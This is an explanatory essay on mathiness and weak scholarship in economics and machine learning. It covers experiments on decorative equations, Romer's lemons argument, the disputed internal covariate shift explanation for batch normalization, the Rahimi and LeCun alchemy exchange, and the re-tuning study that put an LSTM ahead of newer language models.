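Eriksson (2012) ran a small experiment of this kind in *The nonsense math effect*, with paid readers of abstracts instead of reviewers. He had moved from pure mathematics to social science, where he often found mathematics that seemed to be there only to make a paper look impressive.

He recruited 200 American adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid tasks, and offered each $0.50 for about five minutes' work. All reported having a postgraduate degree (a master's for 88%, a doctorate for the rest) and some experience of reading research. Each participant read the abstracts of two published papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper was about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait, and the other about how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers.

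Half of the participants saw an extra sentence at the end of the first abstract, and the other half saw it at the end of the second. The sentence, which Eriksson had adapted from a paper on reaction times, gave the formula for a mathematical model of "sequential effects". Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for. Eriksson subtracted each person's rating of the unaltered abstract from their rating of the altered one. Because he altered each abstract for half of the participants, any difference in the appeal of the two papers cancels out overall.

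The extra sentence raised ratings by 4.7 points on average, but the effect depended on the rater's field:

| Field of degree | Raters | Average change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |

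The intervals, calculated from the standard deviations Eriksson reports, show roughly which true averages are compatible with the data. The effect was no weaker among participants who had read over 100 research reports than among those who had read 10 to 100.

Machine learning reviewers most resemble the participants in the first row, whose ratings did not rise. This is mild evidence that equations don't impress reviewers merely by being there. But a true increase of up to 3 points would still fit the data, and these participants had an easy task. A formula with undefined symbols at the end of an abstract about food sharing looks out of place to anyone used to reading formulas. The theorem in the Adam paper, however, is about Adam, defines its symbols and comes with a proof. A reader has to think about what its convexity assumption excludes to see how little the theorem has to do with training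 a network.

Eriksson acknowledges that he did not test whether mathematical training made the difference, since people with science degrees may also differ from the rest in other ways. He mentions a 2008 experiment by Weisberg and colleagues that suggests knowledge of the subject helps. In it, irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscience experts.

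It is also unclear what impressed the other raters. Eriksson had no comparison group that saw an irrelevant sentence in plain words, and the extra sentence said that the researchers had developed a model. A sociologist who could not read the formula might reasonably have trusted that it belonged there and given credit for the additional work. A reviewer with no time to check a proof is in a similar position. This was a single experiment with two abstracts and one formula, so the exact sizes of the differences deserve little weight.

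### Equations and citations

Eriksson's participants only had to give a score, whereas researchers who cite a paper have often tried to use it, so equations may affect them differently. Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, counted the equations set on their own lines in all 649 papers that three leading journals in ecology and evolution published in 1998. The papers averaged 0.43 of these equations per page, with a maximum of 7.29. Fawcett and Higginson then collected each paper's citations up to May 2011, excluding self-citations, and fitted a statistical model that accounted for the paper's length and journal.

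Each additional equation per page was associated with 22% fewer citations. The drop was 28% for equations in the main text alone, and 35% for citations from non-theoretical papers. Theoretical papers did not cite equation-heavy papers less often, and they cited long papers more often if those papers were dense with equations. The overall pattern also held among the 247 papers with at least one equation, so it isn't just a difference between papers with and without mathematics. Equations in appendices made no detectable difference, but the margin of error ran from 35% fewer citations to 52% more, so this result only weakly supports Fawcett and Higginson's suggestion that authors move equations there.

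The 28% may overstate the effect for papers of ordinary length. The model includes a term that weakens the effect as papers get longer, by a factor of about 1.02 per page. If Fawcett and Higginson measured length from zero, as other figures in their table suggest, 28% is the reduction for a paper with no pages. The reduction for a ten-page paper would be about 12%, since $0.72 \times 1.02^{10} \approx 0.88$. The length term is uncertain, though, and might be zero.

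Several researchers sent critical letters to the journal. Gibbons (2012), in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, let the effect of equations differ between the three journals, which fitted the data better. In *The American Naturalist*, which tends to publish more theory, each additional equation per page multiplied citations by 2.1, compared with about 0.7 for all three journals in the simpler model. Gibbons gives no margin of error, and the size of his figure should be read with the same caution about length, but its direction suggests that equations do not deter readers who expect them. He also pointed out that biologists may care less about theory, and reasonably so, because most proposed theories are probably wrong. Papers with more equations usually contain more theory, so citation counts cannot show whether the equations or the theory puts readers off.

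Fernandes (2012), in *No evidence that equations cause impeded communication among biologists*, objected to treating a correlation as a cause and citations as a measure of understanding. The paper that introduced BLAST, a tool for comparing genetic sequences, had 32,000 citations, he wrote, yet biologists routinely misread the statistic it reports. Chitnis and Smith (2012), in *Mathematical illiteracy impedes progress in biology*, blamed readers. They described a model of malaria immunity that one of them had published entirely in analogies. They had never managed to describe it formally, so nobody could build on it. They also warned that reviewers are less likely to check equations that authors move to an appendix. If so, reviewers are also less likely to notice a decorative theorem there.

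Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Reply to Chitnis and Smith, Fernandes, Gibbons, and Kane*, answered that communicating theory takes more explanation, not fewer equations. Lipton and Steinhardt praise a machine learning example of such writing, a 2013 paper by Léon Bottou and colleagues on counterfactual reasoning (working out what would have happened under a different choice). It covers a lot of mathematics but keeps connecting it to practical problems, and they credit it with encouraging further work on the subject.

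The dispute then moved to physics, where nearly every reader has mathematical training. *Are physicists afraid of mathematics?* (Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas, 2015) plotted citations against equation density for the first 1,000 articles in each of two volumes of *Physical Review Letters*. It found a slight decline in citations when the articles were grouped as Fawcett and Higginson had grouped theirs, but dismissed the decline as well within the error bars. *Comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’* (Higginson and Fawcett, 2016) ran a formal analysis on the same data and found 6% fewer citations for each additional equation per page. *Reply to comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’* (Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas, 2016) maintained that the data were too noisy to show a trend.

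Higginson and Fawcett have the stronger statistical argument. The error bars showed how much individual papers varied, and an average over hundreds of papers is far less uncertain. But Higginson and Fawcett also calculated that 45 equation-heavy articles would have gained 476 citations with half the density of equations. This assumes that the equations caused the shortfall in citations, which the data cannot show.

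These studies count well-explained and decorative equations alike, so they can't show whether readers tell the two apart. They suggest that mathematics can raise a hurried reader's opinion of a paper while reducing how much other researchers use it. If this happens in machine learning, authors still have a reason to add equations, because a paper must satisfy its reviewers to get into a prestigious conference.

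### Romer's market for lemons

Romer was concerned with what readers do after mathematics has disappointed them. He borrowed his argument from the economist George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market. Buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon"), so they offer a price somewhere in between. Owners of good cars find the price too low and withdraw. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer even less, until mostly lemons are left.

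According to Romer, readers cannot easily tell whether an article contains mathematical theory or mathiness. To find out, they have to check that the formal arguments are correct, that the words match the symbols, and that the concepts have measurable consequences. Authors can find out more easily by asking themselves, as Lipton and Steinhardt suggest, whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system to work.

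Romer argues that while mathiness is rare, readers discount every mathematical article a little but still think it worth checking. After enough wasted effort, they stop taking seriously any paper that contains mathematical symbols. Authors then gain nothing from the hard work of real theory, so they stop doing it. Only mathiness remains, which has little value but takes little effort to produce and "might survive as entertainment".

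Romer gives no formula for the point at which readers give up, but a simple one shows why the collapse could be sudden. Let $q$ be the share of mathematical articles that contain real theory, $V$ the value of working through a real one, and $c$ the cost of working through any article. Checking is worthwhile only if

$$qV > c, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad q > \frac{c}{V}$$

If real theory saves a reader ten hours and checking an article takes two, readers will keep checking as long as more than a fifth of the articles are real. Once the share falls below a fifth, they stop, and researchers who still write real theory lose their reward. This fits Romer's view that occasional mathiness does only local, temporary damage, while a large amount could do permanent damage.

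Romer suspected that growth theory had already reached this state. One sign was the mistake in Lucas's proof, which requires a fraction to be less than 1 even though an expression on the same page implies it is greater than 1. Romer was concerned that colleagues, reviewers and editors had all let it through.

His other main example is a 2014 paper by Lucas and Benjamin Moll. In their model, growth settles at a positive rate $\gamma$, but only under an assumption that is hard to justify. They therefore offer an alternative, in which new knowledge arrives at a very low rate $\beta$, and call it "observationally equivalent". A formula much simpler than their model shows the problem Romer found:

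$$g(T) = \gamma\,(1 - e^{-\beta T})$$

For any fixed $\beta$, growth approaches $\gamma$ over time, but at any fixed date $T$, it approaches zero as $\beta$ gets smaller. With $\beta = 0.0001$ per year, growth is only 1% of $\gamma$ after a century. An observer always measures growth at some finite date, and so could easily tell the two economies apart. Romer and others told Lucas and Moll about the problem, but they kept the passage and the *Journal of Political Economy* published it.

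Romer also cites Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman, whose formula implies that the ratio of wealth to income doubles when growth halves. The formula assumes a fixed saving rate after depreciation. Romer learned from another paper that in a typical case this assumption requires saving before depreciation to rise from 18% to 25% of income. He suggests that Piketty and Zucman kept their theory short because readers no longer take theory seriously. This is weaker evidence, since a mainly empirical paper can keep its theory short for other reasons.

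The Lucas examples show that reviewers and editors let faulty mathematics through. But the lemons argument depends on readers having begun to distrust all mathematics and on careful theorists having stopped writing, and the examples do not show that either happened.

### What the argument assumes, and the replies

The argument assumes that readers discover they have wasted their time, but an author who uses mathiness to impress people needs them not to notice. Lipton's colleague described reviewers who give credit for equations, while Romer predicts that readers will give none. Both could be right about different people. A reviewer reads a paper briefly and does not have to build on it, while someone who tries to use it is more likely to find out that the mathematics contributes nothing.

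Romer also assumes that disappointed readers discount mathematics in general, not just the work of those who disappointed them. A used-car buyer may never meet the same seller again, but researchers sign their papers, so a careful theorist can still earn the trust of readers who remember names. Romer himself recalls a time when economists who resorted to mathiness damaged their reputations.

Some specialists may keep checking mathematics after everyone else stops. In Fawcett and Higginson's data, long papers with many equations did well among other theorists, and Reddi and colleagues won an award for a paper that refuted Adam's theorem. Such readers could sustain a smaller market for real theory. The argument also depends on how much effort it takes to produce mathematics and to check it, and both may change when machines do the work.

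Economists who replied to Romer mostly argued about how common mathiness is and what the word means. Joshua Gans, whose reply is included in Bruegel's survey of the debate, argued that the claim of growing mathiness needs testing because anecdotes do not show that a problem is pervasive. His objection is fair, since Romer drew his examples from a few papers in his own specialty, most of them by his opponents in a dispute.

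Noah Smith, in the post that Equitable Growth reproduces, wrote that mathiness "isn't anything new" and that economic theorists use mathematics more to describe ideas in a stylised way than to predict quantities. If he is right, the market for theory has either survived a large share of lemons for decades or collapsed long ago. Romer remembers that theorists took pride in clarity and rigour when he was learning mathematical economics, but neither he nor Smith counts the papers with decorative mathematics.

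Chris House, whom Bruegel also quotes, defended loose mathematics about features that are not the focus of a paper, since it can spare readers a long digression. He wanted central features done properly. If authors followed his rule and marked which parts were central, readers could check a paper faster by concentrating on the steps the conclusion depends on.

Andolfatto (2015) was not sure that "mathiness" had a precise and commonly accepted definition (*in after mathiness of discontent*). His doubt does little to weaken the lemons argument, because readers can lose patience with mathematics without agreeing on a definition. But the test that Gans asked for would need one.

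## Speculation as explanation: batch normalization and internal covariate shift

An explanation in plain words also has to define its terms before anyone can test it. Lipton and Steinhardt's first example of speculation worded as explanation is the reason two Google researchers gave in 2015 for the success of batch normalization, a technique that makes neural networks train faster. Within a year, other researchers began repeating that reason as established fact, but when a group finally tested it directly in 2018, they found evidence against it.

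### What a batch normalization layer computes

A layer of a neural network consists of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, inserted a new operation between these two stages. During training the network processes a batch of $m$ examples together, so each unit has $m$ weighted sums $x_1, \dots, x_m$. The operation computes their mean and variance and uses them to transform each value:

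$$\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(x_i-\mu)^2$$

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad y_i = \gamma\,\hat{x}_i + \beta$$

As in Adam, $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for each unit (this $\beta$ is unrelated to Adam's), so it can restore the original mean and spread if that lowers the loss. After training, fixed averages from the training data replace $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$, so the output for one photograph no longer depends on the others in its batch.

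Suppose a unit's weighted sums for four examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean and variance are both 5, so the normalized values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Adding 100 to all four sums, or multiplying them all by 10, would give the same normalized values.

Ioffe and Szegedy tried this on ImageNet with a version of Inception, a large image network:

| Network | Steps to 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
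|---|---|---|
| Inception | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Also 5 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| Also 30 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The abstract's claim of 14 times fewer training steps refers to the third row. That network differed from the original in several other ways, such as better shuffling of the training examples. But normalization alone more than halved the number of steps. The original network also could not use the higher learning rate, because its parameters grew too large for the computer to represent.

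### The 2015 explanation and its missing measure

Whenever a training step changes a network's earlier layers, the distribution of inputs to the later layers changes too, and those layers have to adapt. Ioffe and Szegedy called this change internal covariate shift, extending the statistical term "covariate shift" beyond its narrower meaning. They argued that the shift slows training, and that batch normalization speeds training up by reducing the shift.

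They also described how the harm could happen. Some networks use the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that is almost flat for inputs far from zero. If changes in earlier layers push a unit's weighted sums into the flat part, its gradients nearly vanish and the layers below it learn slowly. This hypothesis is reasonable and led them to a very useful invention.

The hypothesis is that batch normalization reduces the shift and that a smaller shift makes training faster. Neither claim can be tested without a way to measure a change in a distribution. Lipton and Steinhardt ask which divergence measure Ioffe and Szegedy had in mind, and the 2015 paper never specifies one.

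The choice of measure matters because one measure can show a shift where another shows none. Suppose that early in training a unit's normalized values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and that later half of them are −1 and half are +1. The mean and variance are unchanged, so a measure based on them would show no shift. But the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, another possible measure, would be 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1.

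If only the mean and variance count, the first part of the hypothesis is almost true by construction, because the formula gives $\hat{x}$ a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1 in every batch, although the learned $\gamma$ and $\beta$ can still move the mean and variance of $y$. If the whole distribution counts, the first part is an empirical claim that needs measurements. Ioffe and Szegedy pointed out that the joint distribution of the normalized values can change during training.

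Ioffe and Szegedy's direct evidence came from a small network for recognising handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of 100 sigmoid units. They trained it for 50,000 steps with and without batch normalization. They then chose one "typical" unit from the last hidden layer of each network and plotted the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of its inputs over time. The percentiles moved much less in the normalized network, which also learned faster. They wrote that the changing distributions complicate training and that the stable ones aid it. But the results would look the same if normalization had caused the stability and the faster learning separately.

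Ioffe and Szegedy used similar wording for their ImageNet experiments. Inception with sigmoid units never did better than chance, but with batch normalization and the other changes it reached 69.8% accuracy. They wrote that this "verified that the reduction in internal covariate shift" makes it possible to train such networks. The experiment showed that the normalized network could be trained, but it did not measure the shift.

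Elsewhere in the same paper they were more careful. They suggested that batch normalization might help preserve the size of gradients as they pass through the layers, but called this a conjecture, listed the unrealistic assumptions behind it, and left the precise effect to further study. They also gave a second reason for the technique's success, which readers can check with algebra. If all of a unit's weights grow by a factor of $a$, its normalized output stays the same and the gradient for those weights shrinks by the same factor. Larger weights therefore change more slowly, which helps keep training stable at high learning rates.

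### From hypothesis to common knowledge

In a paper that same year on labelling every pixel of an image, Hyeonwoo Noh, Seunghoon Hong and Bohyung Han called it "well-known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks very hard to optimize. Lipton and Steinhardt quote this as an example of speculation that later authors repeated as fact.

*Normalization Propagation* (2016) built a method on the explanation. Its introduction says that Ioffe and Szegedy had "identified an important problem", and that batch normalization brought a large jump in performance "by addressing internal covariate shift". The new method was meant to address the same problem without computing statistics from each batch. It also had a practical motive, since batch normalization doesn't work when a batch holds a single example. But anyone improving on a technique has to decide which of its effects to preserve, and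 a wrong explanation can lead them to preserve the wrong one.

### Putting the instability back

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the second part of the hypothesis by deliberately making the inputs unstable. By then Ioffe and Szegedy's paper had more than 6,000 citations.

They trained a VGG network, a standard design for image recognition, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Training ran for 15,000 steps with batches of 128 images. With batch normalization, the network trained much faster and scored 83% on the test images, against 80% without it. Yet when they plotted a layer's inputs over the course of training, the distributions seemed only marginally more stable with batch normalization.

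They then trained a third network with random noise added to every value after each batch normalization layer. The noise had a non-zero mean and changed the spread of the values, and they drew new settings for it at every step, so each unit's distribution kept changing. The inputs in this network were visibly less stable than in the plain one. If batch normalization worked by making inputs more stable, the noisy network should have lost most of its advantage. Instead it trained almost as well as the normalized network without noise, and much better than the plain one.

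This is strong evidence against the explanation as most people understood it, because the noise disrupted the quantity that Ioffe and Szegedy wanted to stabilise. It does not show that unstable inputs are harmless, since the plain network did not train at all when Santurkar and colleagues added the same amount of noise to it. In the normalized network, the noisy values pass through the next layer's weights and then reach another batch normalization layer, which removes any shift in mean or scale that has arisen by then. A defender could still argue that the technique helps networks tolerate shifts, but that is a different hypothesis from the one in the 2015 paper.

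### A shift measured by gradients

Santurkar and colleagues considered whether some broader notion of internal covariate shift might still explain the results. Ioffe and Szegedy's underlying worry was that each layer solves a problem that the other layers keep changing. A layer learns from its gradient, so Santurkar and colleagues measured how much a layer's gradient changes when the layers before it are updated:

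$$\text{shift of layer } i \text{ at step } t = \lVert G_{t,i} - G'_{t,i}\rVert$$

$G_{t,i}$ is layer $i$'s gradient with all parameters at their current values. $G'_{t,i}$ is its gradient on the same batch after only the layers before it have been updated.

A two-layer network with one weight per layer shows how this works. Its output is $w_2 w_1 x$, and the loss is half the squared error. With $x = 1$, a target of 1, $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 2$, the output is 2 and the error is 1, which gives $w_2$ a gradient of 1 and $w_1$ a gradient of 2. At a learning rate of 0.1, $w_1$ moves to 0.8. The output is now 1.6, and the gradient for $w_2$ becomes $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$. The shift is 0.52, so about half of the step that $w_2$ was going to take was due to the old value of $w_1$.

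On this measure, batch normalization often increased the shift. The result was clearest in a 25-layer linear network, which Santurkar and colleagues trained on artificial data using all 1,000 examples at every step. The network without normalization had almost no shift throughout training. The normalized network had almost uncorrelated gradients before and after the update, but reached a much lower loss.

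The measured shift depends on how far the earlier layers move in one step, so a network that learns quickly may show a large shift for that reason alone. The result shows that a network can train well with a large shift, but it does not suggest that the shift is useful. An earlier version of the paper, which Lipton and Steinhardt cite, had the subtitle "(no, it is not about internal covariate shift)". The published version concludes more cautiously that the link to performance is "tenuous, at best". The cautious wording is better supported, because the 2015 paper did not define the shift precisely and no experiment can rule out every version of it.

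### A smoother loss as the replacement

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization works by making the loss smoother. A gradient describes the slope of the loss at one point only. If the slope changes abruptly nearby, a large step in the direction of the gradient may land somewhere much worse. If it changes slowly, the optimizer can take large steps safely. The usual definition calls a function $f$ $\beta$-smooth (with yet another $\beta$) if

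$$\lVert \nabla f(\theta_1) - \nabla f(\theta_2)\rVert \le \beta\,\lVert \theta_1 - \theta_2\rVert$$

for all $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, so a smaller $\beta$ means a smoother function.

They paused the VGG networks at various training steps, moved the parameters different distances along the gradient, and recorded the loss and the new gradient each time. The plain network's loss varied over a much wider range than the batch-normalized network's, especially early in training, and its gradients changed by almost two orders of magnitude more. They reported similar behaviour in random directions.

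"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" also tests other kinds of normalization, such as dividing by the average absolute value instead of the standard deviation. These variants trained about as well as batch normalization and made the loss about as smooth, although they left the distributions of layer inputs less stable than in a network without normalization. This is evidence that batch normalization helps by smoothing the loss rather than by reducing internal covariate shift.

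Their mathematical argument starts from a single unit. Let $g_i$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's output for example $i$ in a plain network, and $\hat{y}_i$ the normalized output. Inserting a batch normalization layer after the unit changes the squared length of this gradient to at most

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\left(\sum_i g_i^2 - \frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_i g_i\Big)^2 - \frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_i g_i\hat{y}_i\Big)^2\right)$$

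The two subtracted terms correspond to adding a constant to the whole batch and to rescaling it. Neither changes the normalized values, so the loss has no slope in those directions. For the earlier batch (2, 4, 6, 8), with slopes of 2, −1, 1 and 0, the squared length of the gradient in the plain network is 6, and the bracket is $6 - 1 - 0.8 = 4.2$. If $\gamma = \sigma$, normalization has made the loss flatter at this point. If $\gamma$ is twice $\sigma$, the bound is 16.8, and the gradient may be steeper than before. Santurkar and colleagues argue from measurements, not a proof, that $\sigma$ tends to be large in practice.

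This explanation also has two parts, that normalization makes the loss smoother and that the smoother loss makes training faster. The theorem and the measurements support the first part well, at least for the networks Santurkar and colleagues studied. The second rests on a general principle of optimization and on smoothness and speed having improved together. In the noise experiment they had changed the stability of the inputs, but they ran no similar experiment that changed only the smoothness. Their abstract nevertheless describes the smoothness as "allowing for faster training". They were more careful about why normalized networks do better on new images, offering a link to flat minima only as a possibility for future work.

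The second part needs its own test, because a smoother loss does not always mean faster progress. Ioffe and Szegedy had shown that multiplying the weights before a batch normalization layer by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged and divides the gradient by 10. By the definition above, the loss there becomes 100 times smoother. But at the same learning rate, a step of gradient descent now changes the weights' direction only a hundredth as much. This effect probably does not account for the measured difference, because the plain and normalized VGG networks started from the same standard initialization. But it does show that smoothness has to be judged together with step size.

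Santurkar and colleagues left out residual networks, in which skip connections add a block's input to its output, because these networks seem to provide some of the same benefits as batch normalization. Researchers who later tried to build residual networks without normalization identified several separate benefits. Batch normalization makes the network rely more on the skip connections at the start of training, which corrects a poor initialization. It also makes large batches more efficient, has a regularizing effect (it reduces memorization), and removes a drift in the units' average outputs. These findings suggest that the explanation differs between kinds of network and that no single cause accounts for all the benefits, though they don't refute the smoothness account.

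Transformers, the networks behind large language models, usually normalize the values within each example instead of across a batch. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced the normalization layers with the function $\tanh(\alpha x)$, where the network learns $\alpha$, followed by the usual learned scale and shift. The function squashes extreme values but computes no mean or variance. The altered transformers generally did as well as the normalized ones or better, so fixing those statistics is not essential in a transformer. But the same function worked poorly as a replacement for batch normalization in older residual networks, so this finding does not settle how batch normalization works.

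Even if the smoothness account turns out to be incomplete, it is better scholarship than the account it replaced. Santurkar and colleagues defined smoothness and measured it, so other researchers can look for cases where their account fails.

### Rahimi, LeCun and alchemy

Critics were already using batch normalization to illustrate the field's habits before these experiments. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht received the Test of Time award at the NIPS conference for an older paper on random features, a way to approximate, with less computation, a family of methods with well-developed theory. Synced (2017) reported that Rahimi told the audience, "Machine learning has become alchemy." He used batch normalization as an example of a technique that people relied on without understanding it.

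In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun, then at Facebook, called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. Theorists prefer simple phenomena, he wrote, and take up a complex one only once it has practical importance. He likened criticizing engineers for working ahead of theory to criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot, the founder of thermodynamics.

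LeCun's best argument came from the history of his own field. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years in favor of convex methods that came with proofs. The networks worked well in many situations, but their losses are not convex and nobody could guarantee convergence. LeCun compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them elsewhere. Rejecting Adam because its only theorem covered convex problems would have been the same mistake.

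This is a strong reply to a demand for more theory, but Rahimi and Recht said in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), posted the week after the talk, that the most important part of rigor to them is better experiments. They wanted researchers to run controlled experiments as physicists do, instead of "trying things until they work". They were not asking the field to slow down. They also said that stage fright had made Rahimi skip a sentence saying that batch normalization "works amazingly well in practice".

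In the addendum, Rahimi and Recht withdraw an example from their talk, and their mistake illustrates their own point. They had presented a failed training run as a sign that gradient descent is fragile, but a colleague then traced the failure to a software bug. A change in rounding had turned Adam's $\beta_2$ from 0.999 into 1, so the running average of squared gradients never updated and the program divided by zero.

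Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, agreed that alchemical methods are important and speed everyone up. He described the problem as one of teaching, because experts build an intuition for what works by running many experiments, while newcomers see only whole systems and cannot tell which parts matter. He wanted experts to pass on what they knew through "simple experiments, simple theorems".

After this exchange the two men disagreed less than their first statements suggest. Both valued practical inventions and wanted better understanding. LeCun mainly objected that Rahimi's message was wrong, but he took it as a complaint about missing theory, and Rahimi replied that theory was not the problem. When LeCun told him to work on the theory himself, Rahimi answered that he had tried with a small group and that the task was too large for it. The word "alchemy" may have sounded harsher than Rahimi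 intended. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) mentions that its author often uses the same comparison when teaching cryptography, to describe the period before Claude Shannon and before Diffie and Hellman.

The history of batch normalization supports LeCun's argument about invention, because researchers would have lost years of progress if they had waited for a correct explanation, and they still don't agree on one. It also supports Rahimi's argument about experiments, because the noise test needed only an ordinary network and a small public dataset, and someone could have run it in 2015. Watt's engine would have run whatever he believed about heat, so LeCun's examples justify using a device before anyone understands it, but not presenting a guess about how it works as a finding.

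Several readers of drafts of Lipton and Steinhardt's paper offered another defense of haste, based on an analogy with stochastic gradient descent. It takes noisier steps than exact gradient descent but usually converges faster, so a field that publishes quickly and carelessly might also learn faster. Lipton and Steinhardt accept that this could be true in some cases, but reply that higher standards often require only a few days of experiments and more careful writing. The easiest way to improve the 2015 explanation would have been to write "we suspect" in the abstract.

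### Labelling a guess

Lipton and Steinhardt's example of how to do this is the dropout paper by Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014). The "Motivation" section of *Dropout* draws on a theory about why sex evolved. Sexual reproduction mixes the genes of two parents, so a gene that works only in one particular combination is likely to be separated from the genes it needs. The theory suggests that evolution therefore favours genes that work well with many others. Similarly, dropout switches off units at random, so a unit cannot depend on particular others being present. The heading marks this as the source of the idea, and the paper's results don't depend on the theory being right.

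The dropout paper separates speculation from findings less completely than Lipton and Steinhardt's praise suggests. Srivastava and colleagues kept the biological analogy apart from their findings, but their abstract states without qualification that dropout "prevents units from co-adapting too much", a mechanism the analogy had suggested to them. This claim about how dropout works needs evidence just as much as the claim about internal covariate shift did.

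Steinhardt's example from his own work is the word "coverage" in *Reified Context Models* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2015). The paper concerns programs that predict a sequence, such as the letters of a handwritten word. There are too many possible words to consider, so a common method called beam search keeps only the few most promising candidates at each letter. Steinhardt and Liang argued that such methods are overconfident because they lack coverage of the possible outputs. Their method keeps some possibilities in detail and groups all the rest together.

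Steinhardt later wrote that he had introduced "coverage" without defining it. That is slightly too harsh, because the paper contains a formal condition with that name, which requires the groups of outputs that the method tracks to include the set of all possible outputs. But Steinhardt and Liang use the word differently in their argument. They show that beam search is a special case of their method, and it satisfies the formal condition because it includes the group of all outputs, though it gives that group zero probability. Yet they say that beam search "doesn't have coverage". So a method can meet the definition and still lack the property that is supposed to explain its performance.

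Their experiments give the informal idea some support. They measured what share of handwritten words each method could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, before its accuracy fell below 99%. Beam search answered 16% of the words with 10 candidates and 86% with 200, while their method answered 82%. The two versions of beam search differ only in how many possibilities they consider, so the comparison suggests that considering more improves confidence estimates. Steinhardt and Liang used the larger beam only as a stand-in for an exact calculation, but it is the closest thing in the paper to a test of the explanation.

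## Unexplained gains: re-tuned language models and other repeated comparisons

Researchers agreed that batch normalization made networks train faster but disputed why. For many new network designs, it is less clear that the design itself produced the reported gain, because its inventors had usually tuned it more thoroughly than the baseline. Lipton and Steinhardt's main example is a 2017 study of language models that gave old and new designs the same tuning and found that an old one performed best.

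### Perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text it was not trained on. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th word that actually came next, its perplexity over $N$ words is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\Big)$$

Suppose a text has four words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. These multiply to 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words.

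### Three designs and one tuner

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared three recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry information forward from each step to the next. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) dates from 1997. The Recurrent Highway Network (RHN), from 2016, had set records on several datasets. The third network, also from 2016, uses a repeating unit, or cell, that performed best of the thousands tried in an automated neural architecture search (NAS).

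Earlier results for these designs came from different programs and different amounts of tuning. Melis and colleagues trained all three in the same setup with equal numbers of parameters, either 10 million or 24 million for the word-level tests. They used Google Vizier, an automatic tuner, to set the learning rate, several dropout rates, a penalty on large weights, and the share of parameters used to represent words. Vizier fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next settings to try. Even with six or seven hyperparameters, the search needed thousands of trials.

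These are the perplexities on the test set of Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text:

| Design | Earlier result (parameters) | Re-tuned, 24 million | Re-tuned, 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million) | 58.3 | 59.6 |
| RHN | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 | 63.5 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 | 62.7 |

All three designs improved, but the LSTM improved most. In the earlier results, it was 3.6 points behind the RHN. Re-tuning lowered its perplexity by 10.7 points and the RHN's by only 3.2, so it finished 3.9 points ahead. Melis and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the RHN's inventors had already tuned it heavily. Uneven tuning is hard to avoid, because people who develop a new design keep adjusting it until it works well and have less reason to do the same for the baseline.

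Some of the improvement came from changes to the networks themselves. The tuner could add a layer that compresses the network's output before it predicts a word, which lowered perplexity by 2 to 5 points in some of the smaller or shallower models. But the tuner could do this for all three designs on this dataset, and the four-layer LSTM that reached a perplexity of 58.3 did better without the extra layer.

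The automated search had selected the NAS cell for its performance on Penn Treebank. Even there, re-tuning removed its 5-point lead over the LSTM, which two researchers had designed by hand in 1997. An LSTM with 10 million parameters scored 59.6, about the same as the re-tuned NAS cell with 24 million. It also beat the best result that the cell's inventors had published, 62.4 with 54 million parameters. Whether the LSTM is better than the NAS cell is less certain, because its best score came from a four-layer model and Melis and colleagues tried the NAS cell on this dataset with only one layer. With one layer and 24 million parameters each, the LSTM scored 59.5 and the NAS cell 59.7.

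### How large a real difference has to be

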